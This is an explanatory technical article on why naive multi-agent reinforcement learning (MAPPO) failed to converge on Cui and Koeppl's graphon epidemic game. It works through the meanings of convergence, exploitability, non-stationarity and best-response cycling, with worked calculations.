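# Why naive multi-agent reinforcement learning fails to converge in large populations on random networks

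## What are the agents learning, and what would it mean for them to converge?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) puts several agents into one environment, where each agent's results depend partly on what the others do. Its uses include card games, video games and teams of drones, but large populations are harder. In *Learning Graphon Mean Field Games and Approximate Nash Equilibria*, Cui and Koeppl (2021) trained a standard multi-agent algorithm on an epidemic game with randomly drawn networks, and it did not converge. However, "converge" has at least four meanings in this field, and only one implies that the agents have solved the game.

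### From one agent to a network of agents

A single agent acts in an environment that is in some state at each time step. The agent takes an action and receives a number, the reward, and the state then changes with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. If the probabilities of rewards and state changes stay fixed, the problem is a Markov decision process. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state the agent can observe. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the reward summed over an episode. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and Başar, 2019) reviews algorithms that provably find the best policy in a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions.

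Those proofs assume that the probabilities stay fixed, which fails when other agents are also learning. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) states that an agent that treats the others as part of its environment faces a Markov decision process while their policies are frozen, but not once they learn too. This problem is usually called non-stationarity, meaning that the rewards and transitions one agent faces change during training because the other agents' policies change.

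Cui and Koeppl study a game with N agents on a network. Each agent has its own state and chooses actions knowing only that state and the time. The other agents reach it through one quantity, its neighbourhood mean field:

G_i(x) = (number of agent i's neighbours in state x) / N

Agent i's next state and reward depend only on its own state, its own action and its neighbourhood mean field, G_i. This mean field is a sum over the agent's neighbours divided by N, the size of the whole population, rather than by the number of neighbours. It is therefore small for an agent with few links and zero for an agent with none, and a single neighbour can change it by at most 1/N. Each agent tries to maximise its own total reward.

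The running example is an epidemic game called SIS, after the cycle from susceptible to infected to susceptible. Each agent is either healthy or infected, and at every step it chooses whether to take precautions. An infected agent recovers with probability 0.2 per step whatever it does. A healthy agent that takes precautions cannot catch the infection, while an unprotected one catches it with probability 0.8 times the infected part of its neighbourhood mean field. An agent's reward falls by 2 for each step it is infected and by 0.5 for each step it takes precautions. An episode lasts 50 steps, and each agent starts infected with probability one half.

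An infection lasts five steps on average, with a penalty of 2 per step, so its total penalty is about 10. Suppose the infected mass around an agent stays at g. Without precautions, the agent is infected for a fraction 0.8g/(0.8g + 0.2) of the time. With precautions, it incurs a penalty of 0.5 per step once healthy. The average penalties are equal at g = 1/12, or about 0.083, and precautions are worthwhile above that level. This threshold changes near the end of the episode. Precautions in the last step have no benefit because there is no later step in which the agent could be ill, and one step earlier they are worthwhile only if g exceeds about 0.31. A good policy therefore depends on the time as well as the state. It also never protects an infected agent, since precautions do not speed recovery.

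### Graphons and W-random graphs

Cui and Koeppl draw the game's network from a graphon, a symmetric function W(x, y) on the unit square, with values between 0 and 1, that gives the connection density between positions x and y in a very large network. In *Limits of randomly grown graph sequences*, Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2009) picture a network as a table with one row and one column per node, where a cell is black if the two nodes are linked and white if they are not. As the network grows, the cells shrink, and for suitable sequences of networks the picture approaches a fixed pattern of greys. The graphon is that pattern, and W(x, y) is its darkness at the point (x, y).

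We can sample a finite network from a graphon W by giving each agent a graphon index α, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and then linking each pair of agents independently with probability W evaluated at their two indices. The result is a W-random graph. A sequence of ever larger W-random graphs converges to W with probability 1.

Three graphons recur in this literature. The uniform attachment graphon, W(x, y) = 1 − max(x, y), is the limit of a growth process. At each step k, a new node arrives, and then every unlinked pair gains a link with probability 1/k. A pair can link only after its younger node arrives, so nodes i < j remain unlinked after n steps with probability j/n, which depends only on the younger node, j. In ranked attachment, the node arriving at step k first links to each older node i with probability 1 − i/k, and then every remaining unlinked pair gains a link with probability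 2/k. The limit is W(x, y) = 1 − xy. The Erdős–Rényi graphon is a constant p, so every agent has the same expected number of neighbours.

In the first two, some agents have more neighbours than others, and the gap is wider under uniform attachment. Integrating W over y gives the expected share of the population that an agent is linked to. Under uniform attachment this is (1 − α²)/2, which falls from one half at α = 0 to zero at α = 1. Under ranked attachment it is 1 − α/2, so even the least connected agent is linked to about half the population.

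Five agents, A to E, are enough to work through a draw by hand. Suppose their indices are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 (a real draw would be less evenly spaced). Under uniform attachment, the chance of a link between two agents depends only on the larger of their indices. The table gives that chance for each of the ten pairs, along with one possible outcome of the ten coin flips.

| | B (0.3) | C (0.5) | D (0.7) | E (0.9) |
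|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.1) | 0.7, link | 0.5, link | 0.3, link | 0.1, none |
| B (0.3) | | 0.5, link | 0.3, none | 0.1, none |
| C (0.5) | | | 0.3, none | 0.1, none |
| D (0.7) | | | | 0.1, none |

The link probabilities add up to 3, so this draw, with four links, is slightly denser than average. With the same indices, the average would be 7.7 links under ranked attachment and 5 under Erdős–Rényi with p = 0.5.

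Now suppose B and D are infected. Agent A has three neighbours, two of them infected, so the infected mass around it is 2/5 and its risk if unprotected is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. Agent C has one infected neighbour, so the mass is 1/5 and the risk is 0.16. Agent E has no neighbours and would waste 0.5 on every precaution. Other coin flips could have linked E to everyone, and then its best policy would be quite different.

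Drawing a new network for every episode makes the environment random but leaves it stationary, because every network comes from the same probability distribution. A single agent can learn in such an environment, given enough episodes to average over.

### Best response, Nash equilibrium and exploitability

An agent's best response is the policy that earns it the most reward when every other agent's policy is held fixed. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per agent, in which each is a best response to the rest, so no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. Exploitability measures how far a set of policies is from a Nash equilibrium by how much an agent could gain from such a change, and it is zero at equilibrium.

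Exploitability can be large in the epidemic game. Suppose that no agent ever takes precautions on a very large Erdős–Rényi network with p = 0.5. Half the agents start infected, so the infected mass around each agent is 0.25, and a healthy agent catches the infection with probability 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 per step. Infected agents also recover with probability 0.2 per step, so the infected share stays at one half, and the average agent loses 1 per step, or 50 per episode. If one agent protects itself whenever it is healthy, except in the last two steps, while the others still never do, it loses about 28 per episode. The exploitability of "never protect" is therefore about 22, close to half of the average agent's original loss.

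Universal caution is not an equilibrium either, because any single agent would eventually do better to stop protecting itself. If all healthy agents protect themselves, no new infections occur and the infected share shrinks by a fifth each step. By step 10 the infected mass around an agent is below 0.03, so an agent that skips protection for one step has about a 2 percent chance of infection. Infection reduces its return by at most about 10, so the expected loss is roughly 0.2, less than the 0.5 it would lose by taking the precaution.

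An exact equilibrium may be too strict a goal for a finite population. Zhang and colleagues note that a discounted Markov game with finitely many states and actions always has a Nash equilibrium, though not necessarily a unique one, but they assume that every agent sees the whole state. In the network game each agent sees only its own state, which, as Cui and Koeppl point out, makes existence hard to establish. They instead use an approximate equilibrium, in which all but a small fraction p of agents can gain at most ε by deviating. They exempt this fraction because a few agents can always end up with neighbourhoods that look nothing like the graphon, as E would if the coins had linked it to everyone.

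When they evaluate solutions, they also report exploitability averaged over agents, because finding the maximum over all graphon indices is intractable. This is a sensible compromise, but the average can be low even when a few agents could gain a great deal by changing their strategies.

### Four meanings of "converge"

The weakest meaning of convergence is that returns level off. Researchers usually plot returns because training already produces them, but a flat curve is weak evidence of equilibrium. In the population that never protects, every agent's expected return stays at −50 even though each could gain 22. A curve of the agents' summed returns is even less informative. In rock–paper–scissors, the winner's gain is the loser's loss, so the total is always zero, however much the two players change their policies. Returns can also fluctuate when no policy changes. This happens on networks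 redrawn every episode, because infection spreads more when the draw is denser.

Agents can also earn a high return without being near an equilibrium. The survey *Learning in Mean Field Games* (2022) distinguishes equilibrium from the social optimum, the policy that maximises the average reward when everyone adopts it, and notes that the average agent does at least as well at the optimum as at any equilibrium. Total reward can therefore rise while the agents move away from equilibrium.

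Policies that stop changing are better evidence, but they may have stopped for reasons unrelated to the game. The learning rate may have decayed until updates became negligible, or the agents may have stopped trying one of the actions. An agent that never protects itself gathers no data on what protection is worth, so its policy can stay the same for the rest of training.

In a third sense, learning converges if the average of the policies over the whole of training converges. This can happen even when the policies themselves cycle. In rock–paper–scissors, for example, one learner may drift towards rock, the other towards paper, and the first then towards scissors, and the cycle continues. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (2017) proves that, for a broad family of learning rules (follow-the-regularised-leader), play keeps returning close to where it started and never settles in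 two-player zero-sum games with an equilibrium that gives every action some probability. The cycling is therefore not an accident of tuning. *Evolutionary Game Theory Squared* (2020) shows that under the replicator dynamics, a standard model of such learning, average strategies and average payoffs still converge to those of the Nash equilibrium in a wider class of zero-sum games, even though play itself never settles.

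Averages are of limited use in practice. The agents never played the average policy during training, and averaging the weights of neural networks does not average the policies they encode. *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games* (Fiez and Sim, 2021) also shows that the time average can fail to converge when payoffs vary periodically, even in very simple cases where the equilibrium stays fixed.

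The fourth meaning is that exploitability approaches zero. Only this meaning compares what the agents did with what they could have done instead, so any claim to have solved the population game must rest on it. With finitely many agents, the realistic target is a small positive number. *A Variational Inequality Approach to Independent Learning in Static Mean-Field Games* (2025) reports the largest exploitability of any agent in populations of 20, 100 and 1,000 that learn independently in one-shot games. The final value was lower in the larger populations, although the curves kept oscillating late in training. These games have no network and no states that change over time, so the results don't settle what happens in the epidemic game, but they do show that having many learners does not by itself make learning fail.

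Measuring exploitability takes a lot of computation because each check requires solving a new learning problem. *Networked Communication for Mean-Field Games with Function Approximation and Empirical Mean-Field Estimation* (2024) describes a typical shortcut, which is to pause training, let one agent learn for ten more rounds while the others keep their policies fixed, and compare its best return with the others' average return. The agent then goes back to its old policy and training resumes. If the deviating agent learns badly, the population looks closer to equilibrium than it is. In games where agents gain by copying one another, an agent gains little by deviating even if it learns well, and the measure falls less clearly as training goes on.

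Zhang and colleagues describe a long dispute over whether Nash equilibrium is the right goal. Critics object that it assumes agents can reason about one another without limit, and some researchers have proposed "cyclic equilibria", in which agents rotate forever through a fixed set of policies. The objection is weaker for the epidemic game, where the question is whether an algorithm can find a stable pattern of precautions at all.

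### PPO and its multi-agent versions

Cui and Koeppl's failed run used a multi-agent form of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced for single agents in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO runs the current policy and records what happens. For each recorded action, it estimates an advantage, meaning how much better the action turned out than the agent's usual result from that state. A second network, the critic, provides the estimate of the usual result by learning to predict returns. PPO then makes several passes over the same data, raising the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowering the probability of the others. Finally, it discards the data and starts again with the new policy.

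Several passes over one batch can push a policy much too far, so PPO removes the incentive for large changes. Let r be the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and A its advantage. PPO maximises the average of

min( r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

where "clip" cuts r off at the two limits and ε is typically 0.2. Suppose a healthy agent protected itself with probability 0.5 and this turned out well. The objective rewards a higher probability up to 0.6 and nothing beyond. If it turned out badly, the reward for lowering the probability stops at 0.4. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with ε = 0.2 and −0.39 with no limit at all. The limit is a soft one. As the textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for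 Robotics* (2026) stresses, clipping restricts what the objective rewards and does not bound the change in the policy itself. It also applies to one agent's policy at a time. A hundred agents that each change a little can together change the infection level a lot.

The simplest way to extend PPO to many agents is independent PPO (IPPO), where each agent runs PPO with a critic that sees only what that agent sees. This is a form of independent learning, in which each agent treats the others as part of its environment. IPPO has no convergence guarantee in general, but *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) found that it matched or beat more elaborate methods on a popular set of cooperative combat tasks.

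Multi-agent PPO (MAPPO) changes the critic. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) tests a version in which the critic also receives information about the other agents. This centralised critic only estimates advantages during training, so the trained agents can act on their own observations without it. The paper also uses parameter sharing wherever agents have the same observations and actions available, which means that they all use one policy network and differ only in their inputs. In the epidemic game, the inputs would be the agent's health, its graphon index and the time. Sharing lets every agent's experience train the same network, but it also means that no agent changes its policy alone during training, whereas exploitability measures what an agent could gain by doing so.

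Yu and colleagues define IPPO and MAPPO for agents that share a common reward. The epidemic game has no common reward, since each agent loses reward for its own infections and precautions. Applying MAPPO to it therefore requires choosing what the critic should predict. A critic trained on each agent's own return pushes policies towards best responses, and so towards a Nash equilibrium if the process settles. A critic trained on the population's total return pushes them towards the social optimum, where an individual agent could still gain a lot by deviating.

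## What happened when multi-agent PPO was trained on randomly drawn networks?

Cui and Koeppl trained MAPPO on the epidemic game and reported that it "fails to converge at all". They cover the run in one figure and three sentences near the end of their appendix. Most of the paper is about a method that replaces the finite population with an infinite one, and MAPPO appears only as the ordinary alternative. The run is still the main direct evidence that standard multi-agent learning fails on this game.

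### The run and its settings

Each episode began with new graphon indices and a new W-random graph linking the agents. Agents don't see their links in this game, but they could observe their own index. Except on Erdős–Rényi networks, an agent can use its index to estimate roughly how exposed it is, even though the index changes each episode.

Cui and Koeppl reused the settings from their single-agent PPO experiments, in which one learner faces a population that stands still while it learns.

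| Setting | Value | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.00005 | Size of each gradient step |
| Clip parameter | 0.2 | How large a change in an action's probability the objective rewards |
| Batch | 4,000 samples | Data collected before each round of updates |
| Minibatch | 128 samples | Data used for each gradient step |
| Passes per batch | 30 | How many times PPO reuses the same data |
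| Entropy coefficient | 0.01 | Bonus for keeping the policy random |
| Discount rate | 1 | Weight of later rewards (here, full weight) |
| GAE lambda | 0.99 | How far advantages rest on observed rewards rather than the critic's predictions |
| KL target | 0.006 | Intended change in the policy per batch |

Some of these settings are conservative. The KL divergence measures how far the new action probabilities are from the old ones, and a value of 0.006 corresponds to moving a probability from 0.5 to about 0.555. That is tighter than the clip, which rewards changes up to 0.6. Other settings are less conservative. Thirty passes over 4,000 samples in minibatches of 128 come to about 940 gradient steps before PPO collects new data. A lambda of 0.99 also makes the advantages noisy, because the estimate for one precaution includes much of the agent's luck over the rest of the episode.

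Cui and Koeppl do not state whether the batch size of 4,000 samples counts steps of the whole population or each agent's steps separately, and the two would be very different learning problems. An episode lasts 50 steps. With 100 agents, a batch of 4,000 population steps would cover 80 episodes, each with its own network, and contain 400,000 individual decisions. If each agent's steps were counted separately, one episode would yield 5,000 samples, so a batch would cover less than one episode and every update would fit the policy to the course of infection on a single network.

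### What the figure can establish

The left panel of the figure plots the sum of the agents' expected returns during training. The right panel shows the final policy's probability of taking precautions when healthy.

Neither panel measures distance from equilibrium. The left panel plots summed returns, which don't show how much an agent could gain by deviating and may vary with which network is drawn as well as with the policies. The right panel shows a single moment, so readers can't tell from it whether a policy was still cycling when training stopped or had become stuck at a poor solution. Several snapshots from late in training would have helped distinguish the two.

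Exploitability would have been the better measure, but Cui and Koeppl give reasons for not computing it in finite populations. They would have to check almost every agent. Finding the best deviation is intractable, because an agent's own health is not enough to predict what happens next, and the state of the whole population is too large to work with. The computation needed to estimate all the agents' returns accurately also grows quickly with N.

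These are good reasons, but another option needed less computation. If the MAPPO policy depends only on health, graphon index and time, it has the same form as the policies their own method produces. They could have put it into the infinite-population model, computed the resulting infection levels, and found the best response by working backwards from the last step, as they did for their own solutions and for a policy that acts at random. The result would be exact only in the limit of many agents, but it would show whether MAPPO ended up close to equilibrium or did no better than the policy that acts at random.

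### The explanation offered

Cui and Koeppl attribute the failure to one cause, which they describe as "the non-stationarity of the other agents" in the appendix and "the non-stationarity of the environment" in the main text. The appendix wording is more exact, because redrawing the network leaves the environment stationary and only the other agents' learning makes it non-stationary.

Non-stationarity may well be the right explanation, but the experiment does not test it. A test would need a second run that differs in only one respect, such as freezing all agents but one or using the same network in every episode. In the single run, everything varies at once, so non-stationarity remains a reasonable guess based on what researchers already knew about multi-agent learning.

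### Missing details

The text and caption omit several facts that a reader would need to repeat the run:

- the number of agents
- which graphon generated the networks
- how many random seeds the curve represents
- what information the centralised critic received, and whose return it learned to predict
- whether anyone tried other settings

The population size is the most serious gap because the argument is about large populations. Elsewhere in the paper, Cui and Koeppl evaluate their solutions on finite networks of up to 100 agents, so the upper end may also be 100 here, but this is a guess.

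Tuning matters almost as much. For their own method on the epidemic game, Cui and Koeppl searched for the lowest temperature at which it still converged. The temperature controls how far a softmax policy departs from always choosing the best action. They estimate that this search and the same search on a second game took about 2,500 hours on a single processor core. The experiments they do not itemise, which seem to include the MAPPO run, took about 250 hours in total. They report no comparable search for MAPPO, and a workable algorithm can perform very badly with borrowed settings. They call the run a "straightforward application" and do not present it as the best MAPPO can do.

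The accompanying material does not answer these questions. The README of *gmfg learning*, the official code repository, lists commands for training in the infinite-population model, evaluating the results on finite networks and measuring the exploitability of a random policy, but none for training MAPPO. Cui's doctoral dissertation, *Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Mean Field Games* (2024), reprints the figure in an appendix. Its introduction lists simultaneous learning as one of several difficulties in multi-agent learning, along with agents' limited information and the problem of defining what they should learn.

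### Two mismatches in the comparison

MAPPO was an odd choice for the epidemic game because Yu and colleagues designed it for teams with a common reward, which the game lacks. The likely explanation for its failure depends on whose return it maximised.

The left panel plots the agents' summed return, which is compatible with two training set-ups. If all agents shared one policy network and learned from the population's total return, they would be improving a single objective, and a failure to settle would point towards noisy gradients or steps that were too large. If each agent instead learned from its own return, the agents' interests would conflict, and one agent's improvement could make another's policy obsolete. Cui compares IPPO and MAPPO with a mean-field form of PPO later in the dissertation, but in a chapter on cooperative problems, where this ambiguity does not arise.

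The other mismatch is the game. Cui and Koeppl also got single-agent PPO to work with their graphon method, but on a different problem, an investment game in which each agent is a firm whose product has a quality from 0 to 9. Investing costs 2 per step and may raise the quality by one level, though success is less likely the higher the quality already is. Profit rises with a firm's own quality and falls with the quality of its neighbours' products. PPO reached an exploitability of about 2, compared with more than 30 for a random policy.

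They did not get the same result on the epidemic game. Their method needed softmax policies to converge there, and a softmax policy requires an estimate of each action's value. They explain that PPO could not produce such a policy because its critic estimates only the value of a state.

| | MAPPO on the finite population | Graphon method with PPO | Graphon method with exact solution |
|---|---|---|---|
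| Epidemic game | Did not converge | No result | Converged with softmax policies |
| Investment game | No result | Exploitability about 2 | Converged, without softmax on two of three graphons |

No row contains results for both MAPPO and the graphon method with PPO. The method that succeeded on the epidemic game differs from MAPPO in at least three ways: it works with an infinite population, it computes action values exactly instead of learning them from samples, and it uses softmax policies at a chosen temperature. Any of these could explain the difference in outcome. The MAPPO run included an entropy bonus, which also keeps a policy random, but its coefficient of 0.01 is not on the same scale as the temperatures of 0.101 to 0.3 that the graphon method needed.

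Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Regularized Graphon Mean-Field Games with Unknown Graphons*, have since designed a version of PPO for regularised graphon games, in which the agents' objective favours some randomness, and proved that it converges. Running it and MAPPO on the same epidemic game, with equal tuning, would be a much fairer comparison. Cui and Koeppl also left out an earlier family of mean-field learning algorithms, because those require agents to observe their neighbours' average action, so MAPPO is the only algorithm they compare with their own.

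### Candidate causes

At least five things could have stopped the run from converging, and more than one may have contributed.

Cui and Koeppl say that training fails to converge because each agent's opponents keep changing their behaviour. A rough calculation shows how sensitive the epidemic game is to such changes. On a very large Erdős–Rényi network with p = 0.5, if healthy agents protect themselves with probability 0.4, the infected share settles at one sixth. The infected mass around each agent is then 1/12, the level at which precautions break even. If everyone raises the probability of protection to 0.45, the infected share falls to one eleventh and precautions stop being worthwhile, while at 0.35 it rises to about 23 percent and they are clearly worthwhile. The KL target allows a change of about five percentage points per batch, which is enough to reverse what each agent should do.

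Gradient noise and step size could produce a similar curve without strategic conflict. The settings came from a problem with one learner and a fixed population, and a batch may have covered either 80 networks or only part of one.

How densely the agents are connected may also matter. With 100 agents, the average agent has about 33 neighbours under uniform attachment and 75 under ranked attachment, so its infections depend on the choices of dozens of others. Sparser networks might be easier to learn on, even with the same number of agents.

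Redrawing the random networks adds a separate difficulty because it changes both which agents are linked to each other and which are well connected.

Finally, the best responses may cycle. When infection is high, everyone's best response is to take precautions. Infection then collapses, everyone's best response is to stop, and infection rises again. Cui studied a similar epidemic game with infinitely many agents and no network, and computed the best responses exactly. Fixed-point iteration, which alternates between finding the best response to a mean field and finding the mean field that response produces, did not converge. Nor did fictitious play, which averages over past rounds to smooth out the swings. Sampling noise, random links and a finite population cannot explain this result, because the game had none of them. MAPPO changes its policy in small steps, so it may not behave the same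 way, but the game itself may be part of the reason it fails to converge.

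## Why can agents that all learn at once fail to settle?

Cui and Koeppl attribute their failed run to the other agents, which keep changing their behaviour as they learn. This is the standard explanation for trouble in multi-agent learning, and it can be stated exactly in mathematical terms. But it may not be the whole explanation, because in a simplified version of the epidemic game, agents that always switch to their best response never settle, even if each agent knows the exact infection level.

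### The environment one agent faces

Suppose first that every agent sees the full state s of the game, including everyone's health. The game has a reward function R_i for each agent and a transition function P, and both depend on what all the agents do. Agent i controls only its own action, a_i, so it experiences an average over what the others might do:

r_i(s, a_i) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) · R_i(s, a_i, a₋ᵢ)

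P_i(s′ | s, a_i) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) · P(s′ | s, a_i, a₋ᵢ)

Both sums run over every combination of actions a₋ᵢ that the other agents could take, and π₋ᵢ is the probability of each combination under their current policies. R_i and P are fixed, but the weights π₋ᵢ change whenever another agent updates its policy, so r_i and P_i can change with every update. In *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017) identify π₋ᵢ as the part that changes in the equation defining an agent's action values.

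An agent in the epidemic game sees much less than the full state, so it must also average over the others' health. Its reward function stays fixed, because the penalties depend only on its own infections and precautions. As the others learn, only one transition probability changes, the risk of infection without precautions, which equals 0.8 times the expected infected mass around the agent. That mass depends on what the others did at earlier steps, so the effect of a change in their policies builds up over the episode. On a very large Erdős–Rényi network with p = 0.5, the risk at step 10 is about 0.2 if the others never take precautions and about 0.02 if they take them whenever they are healthy.

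In Cui and Koeppl's investment game, it is the reward that moves, because a firm's profit depends on the quality of its neighbours' products.

These shifts can change which policy is better. The table gives one agent's expected total reward over the 50 steps of the epidemic game, on the same Erdős–Rényi network.

| The agent's own policy | Others never protect | Others protect whenever healthy |
|---|---|---|
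| Never protect | −50 | about −11 |
| Protect whenever healthy | about −29 | about −29 |

The bottom row is constant because a protected agent cannot catch the infection, whatever the others do. In the top row, the same policy loses more than four times as much in one population as in the other. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes non-stationarity in these terms, explaining that an agent's expected return can change from one update to the next even though its own policy has stayed the same.

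### What the convergence proofs assume

Q-learning, a standard single-agent algorithm, estimates the return from each action in each state. After each action, it moves the estimate for that action and state a little towards a target, which is the reward just received plus the estimated value of the best action in the next state. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) restates the classic result that these estimates converge to the correct values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and its step sizes meet certain conditions, typically by shrinking over time so that random errors average out.

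Learning with shrinking steps works only if there is one correct set of values to converge to, which requires fixed reward and transition probabilities. When other agents are also learning, the correct values change. Shrinking steps can then do harm, because an agent with tiny steps can no longer keep up with others that are still changing.

The probabilities can stay fixed even when the network is randomly redrawn and the infection level rises and falls within an episode, provided the agent observes the time. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues add that single-agent algorithms suffice when the other agents' policies are frozen, but their argument assumes that the agent sees the full state. An agent in a finite epidemic game does not see the full state, so freezing the others' policies would leave it with a stationary but only partly observed problem.

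Learning can still succeed without the proof, as IPPO's results on cooperative combat tasks showed. Foerster and colleagues suggest that an independent learner can cope if it gradually tracks the others' policies. Zhang and colleagues describe two useful properties of a learning algorithm. It is "rational" if it finds a best response when the other agents' policies stay fixed, and "stable" if its own policy eventually stops changing. If every agent's algorithm is both, the agents reach a Nash equilibrium. Standard reinforcement learning aims at rationality, so the main difficulty in a population of such learners is getting all their policies to stop changing.

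### Why old data misleads

Many algorithms store past experience in a memory and train on random samples from it, a technique called experience replay. With one agent this is safe, because an action that led to infection with probability 0.2 last week still does. With many learners, the memory mixes data from times when the other agents behaved differently. Suppose half of an agent's data on step 10 comes from a time when nobody protected themselves and half from a time when everybody did. The agent would estimate its risk of infection at about 0.11, which was not the true risk at either time. Precautions are worthwhile above a risk of about 0.07, so the agent would take them even though the current risk is only 0.02.

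Foerster and colleagues tested replay on battles in the video game StarCraft, in which three or five soldiers, each a separate Q-learner, fought an equal number controlled by the game. They tried two remedies. The first weights each stored sample by how much more or less likely the other agents' recorded actions are under their current policies than under their policies at the time. This weight is a product with one factor for each of the other agents, and it can vary wildly, so they had to limit it to between 0.01 and 2. The second, which they call a fingerprint, shows the learner how old a sample is through two extra inputs, the training iteration and the probability with which agents were then choosing actions at random.

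Ordinary replay still beat no replay in every setting, so stale data was better than too little variety. The fingerprint greatly improved learning for networks that had no memory of earlier observations, while the weights helped only slightly. Networks with this memory gained less, and nothing in the three-soldier battles, apparently because they could already tell early training from late by how randomly their teammates moved. The fingerprint's benefit is good evidence that teammates' changing behavior was part of the problem, since marking the age of the data would hardly help if old and new data agreed.

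The finding applies less to MAPPO, which discards each batch after using it, so its data is never very old. However, all the agents still change between batches.

### One learning router, then two

Experiments that change only the number of learners are a more direct test. *Analysis of Independent Learning in Network Agents* (Tayeen, Biswal and colleagues, 2022) reports one with routers that learn where to forward data packets. The simulated network has 11 routers and 18 links, and one user requests data from one source at a constant rate. A learning router chooses which of two neighbours to send its next batch of requests to. Its reward falls with the average reply time, and each packet it has to resend carries a penalty equivalent to four seconds.

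In the first run, only a router called N3 learned, and the rest already used the best route. In the second run, N9, one of the two routers N3 could choose, learned at the same time as N3. N3's rewards were then lower and fluctuated more. Tayeen and colleagues attribute this to N3's delays now depending on where N9 sent its packets, while N9's traffic depended on N3.

This design is much better than a single run in which everything varies, but adding a second learner changed two things: N9 stopped using the best route and began to experiment, and its policy began to change over time. Experimenting alone would make N3's rewards lower and noisier, even if N9 chose at random with fixed probabilities and never learned. A third run in which N9 behaved that way would have separated the effect of randomness from the effect of a changing policy. Tayeen and colleagues also show the result only as curves,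 so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

They also trained four routers at once and compared them with a simple rule that always uses the path with the shortest delay. The rule delivered 10 to 36 percent more data. Non-stationarity was again only one possible reason. The routers often had to make their next choice before they received the result of the last one, and they could not detect whether two apparently separate routes shared a congested link further on. Replay made N3's rewards steadier, but they did not rise as training went on.

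### Best responses that never settle

The epidemic game might not settle even if none of these difficulties existed and every agent knew the exact infection level and could compute its best response without error. A calculation on a simplified version of the game, which is not Cui and Koeppl's own, shows this. It assumes an infinite population on an Erdős–Rényi graphon with p = 0.5, ignores the end of the episode, and has all healthy agents take precautions with the same probability q at every step.

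Let x be the prevalence, meaning the infected share of the population. The infected mass around every agent is then x/2, and a healthy agent without precautions catches the infection with probability 0.4x. From one step to the next, prevalence becomes

x′ = 0.8x + 0.4(1 − q)·x·(1 − x)

The first term counts the infected agents who have not yet recovered, and the second counts new infections. If q is below one half, prevalence settles at

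x = 1 − 1 / (2(1 − q))

and if q is one half or more, the infection dies out.

Precautions are worthwhile once the infected mass exceeds 1/12, so here the threshold is a prevalence of 1/6.

If nobody takes precautions, prevalence settles at 1/2, three times the threshold of 1/6, so everyone should start taking them. If every healthy agent does, prevalence falls by a fifth each step, from 0.5 to 0.4, 0.32, 0.256, 0.205 and 0.164. After five steps it is below the threshold, so everyone should stop. The infection then spreads again and the cycle repeats.

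The cycle would be mild if agents reacted at every step, because they would switch behavior as soon as prevalence crossed 1/6. But in training, they usually change their policies only between batches of whole episodes. After 20 steps of universal precautions, prevalence has fallen to about 0.6 percent, so the data comes from a population in which precautions stopped being worthwhile long before.

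The equilibrium is a 40 percent rate of precautions, which keeps prevalence at the threshold and leaves every agent indifferent between its two actions. A deterministic best response never produces this rate, because it makes every agent protect itself above the threshold and none do so below it. At the threshold itself, breaking the tie in favour of either action moves the whole population away from equilibrium. (Another equilibrium, with no infection, is unstable because a small outbreak would at first grow by 20 percent per step.) A softmax policy can produce intermediate probabilities, which is consistent with Cui and Koeppl's finding that their method converged on this game only with a softmax policy.

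The population could also be in equilibrium without randomness. If a third of the agents always protected themselves and the rest never did, prevalence would also be 1/6, and no agent would gain by switching groups. But the agents all face the same infection level, so they all compute the same best response, and nothing determines which agents should join which group. In the full game, agents can also vary their precautions over the 50 steps, so it may have deterministic equilibria that this version lacks.

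Agents can avoid cycling if they change their policies slowly enough for the infection level to respond, because they are then pushed towards the 40 percent rate from both above and below. They cycle when they overshoot that rate, which depends on how far they move before they see the effect of their combined change. Cui's failed fixed-point iterations jumped all the way to the best response, whereas PPO takes smaller steps.

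### No learning rule works in every game

Hart and Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that no "uncoupled" learning rule can converge to a Nash equilibrium in every game, according to *Convergence and Connectivity* (Leonte, Hussain and colleagues, 2025). A rule is uncoupled if the way a player changes its strategy can depend on what the other players do, but not on their payoffs.

Most practical algorithms are uncoupled, including IPPO. MAPPO is uncoupled too if its critic predicts each agent's own return, since seeing other agents' states does not reveal their rewards. If the critic predicts the population's total return, MAPPO uses everyone's rewards and the theorem does not apply.

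*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) presents a game in which even learning rules that use everyone's payoffs can fail to converge to a Nash equilibrium. The game is a variant of rock–paper–scissors with two players and three actions each, and its Nash equilibria form a closed loop in the space of strategies. If play converged to the loop from every starting point, the loop would need the same basic topology as the whole space, but the loop has a hole and the space does not. Play from some starting points must therefore go elsewhere.

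The theorem covers rules in which the players' current strategies completely determine their next ones, with no randomness or memory of earlier play. It also requires a degenerate game (roughly, one with exact ties in its payoffs), and almost all games are non-degenerate. For any non-degenerate game, Milionis and colleagues construct a rule that converges to the equilibria. But constructing it takes exponential time unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false, and they suspect that no faster construction exists.

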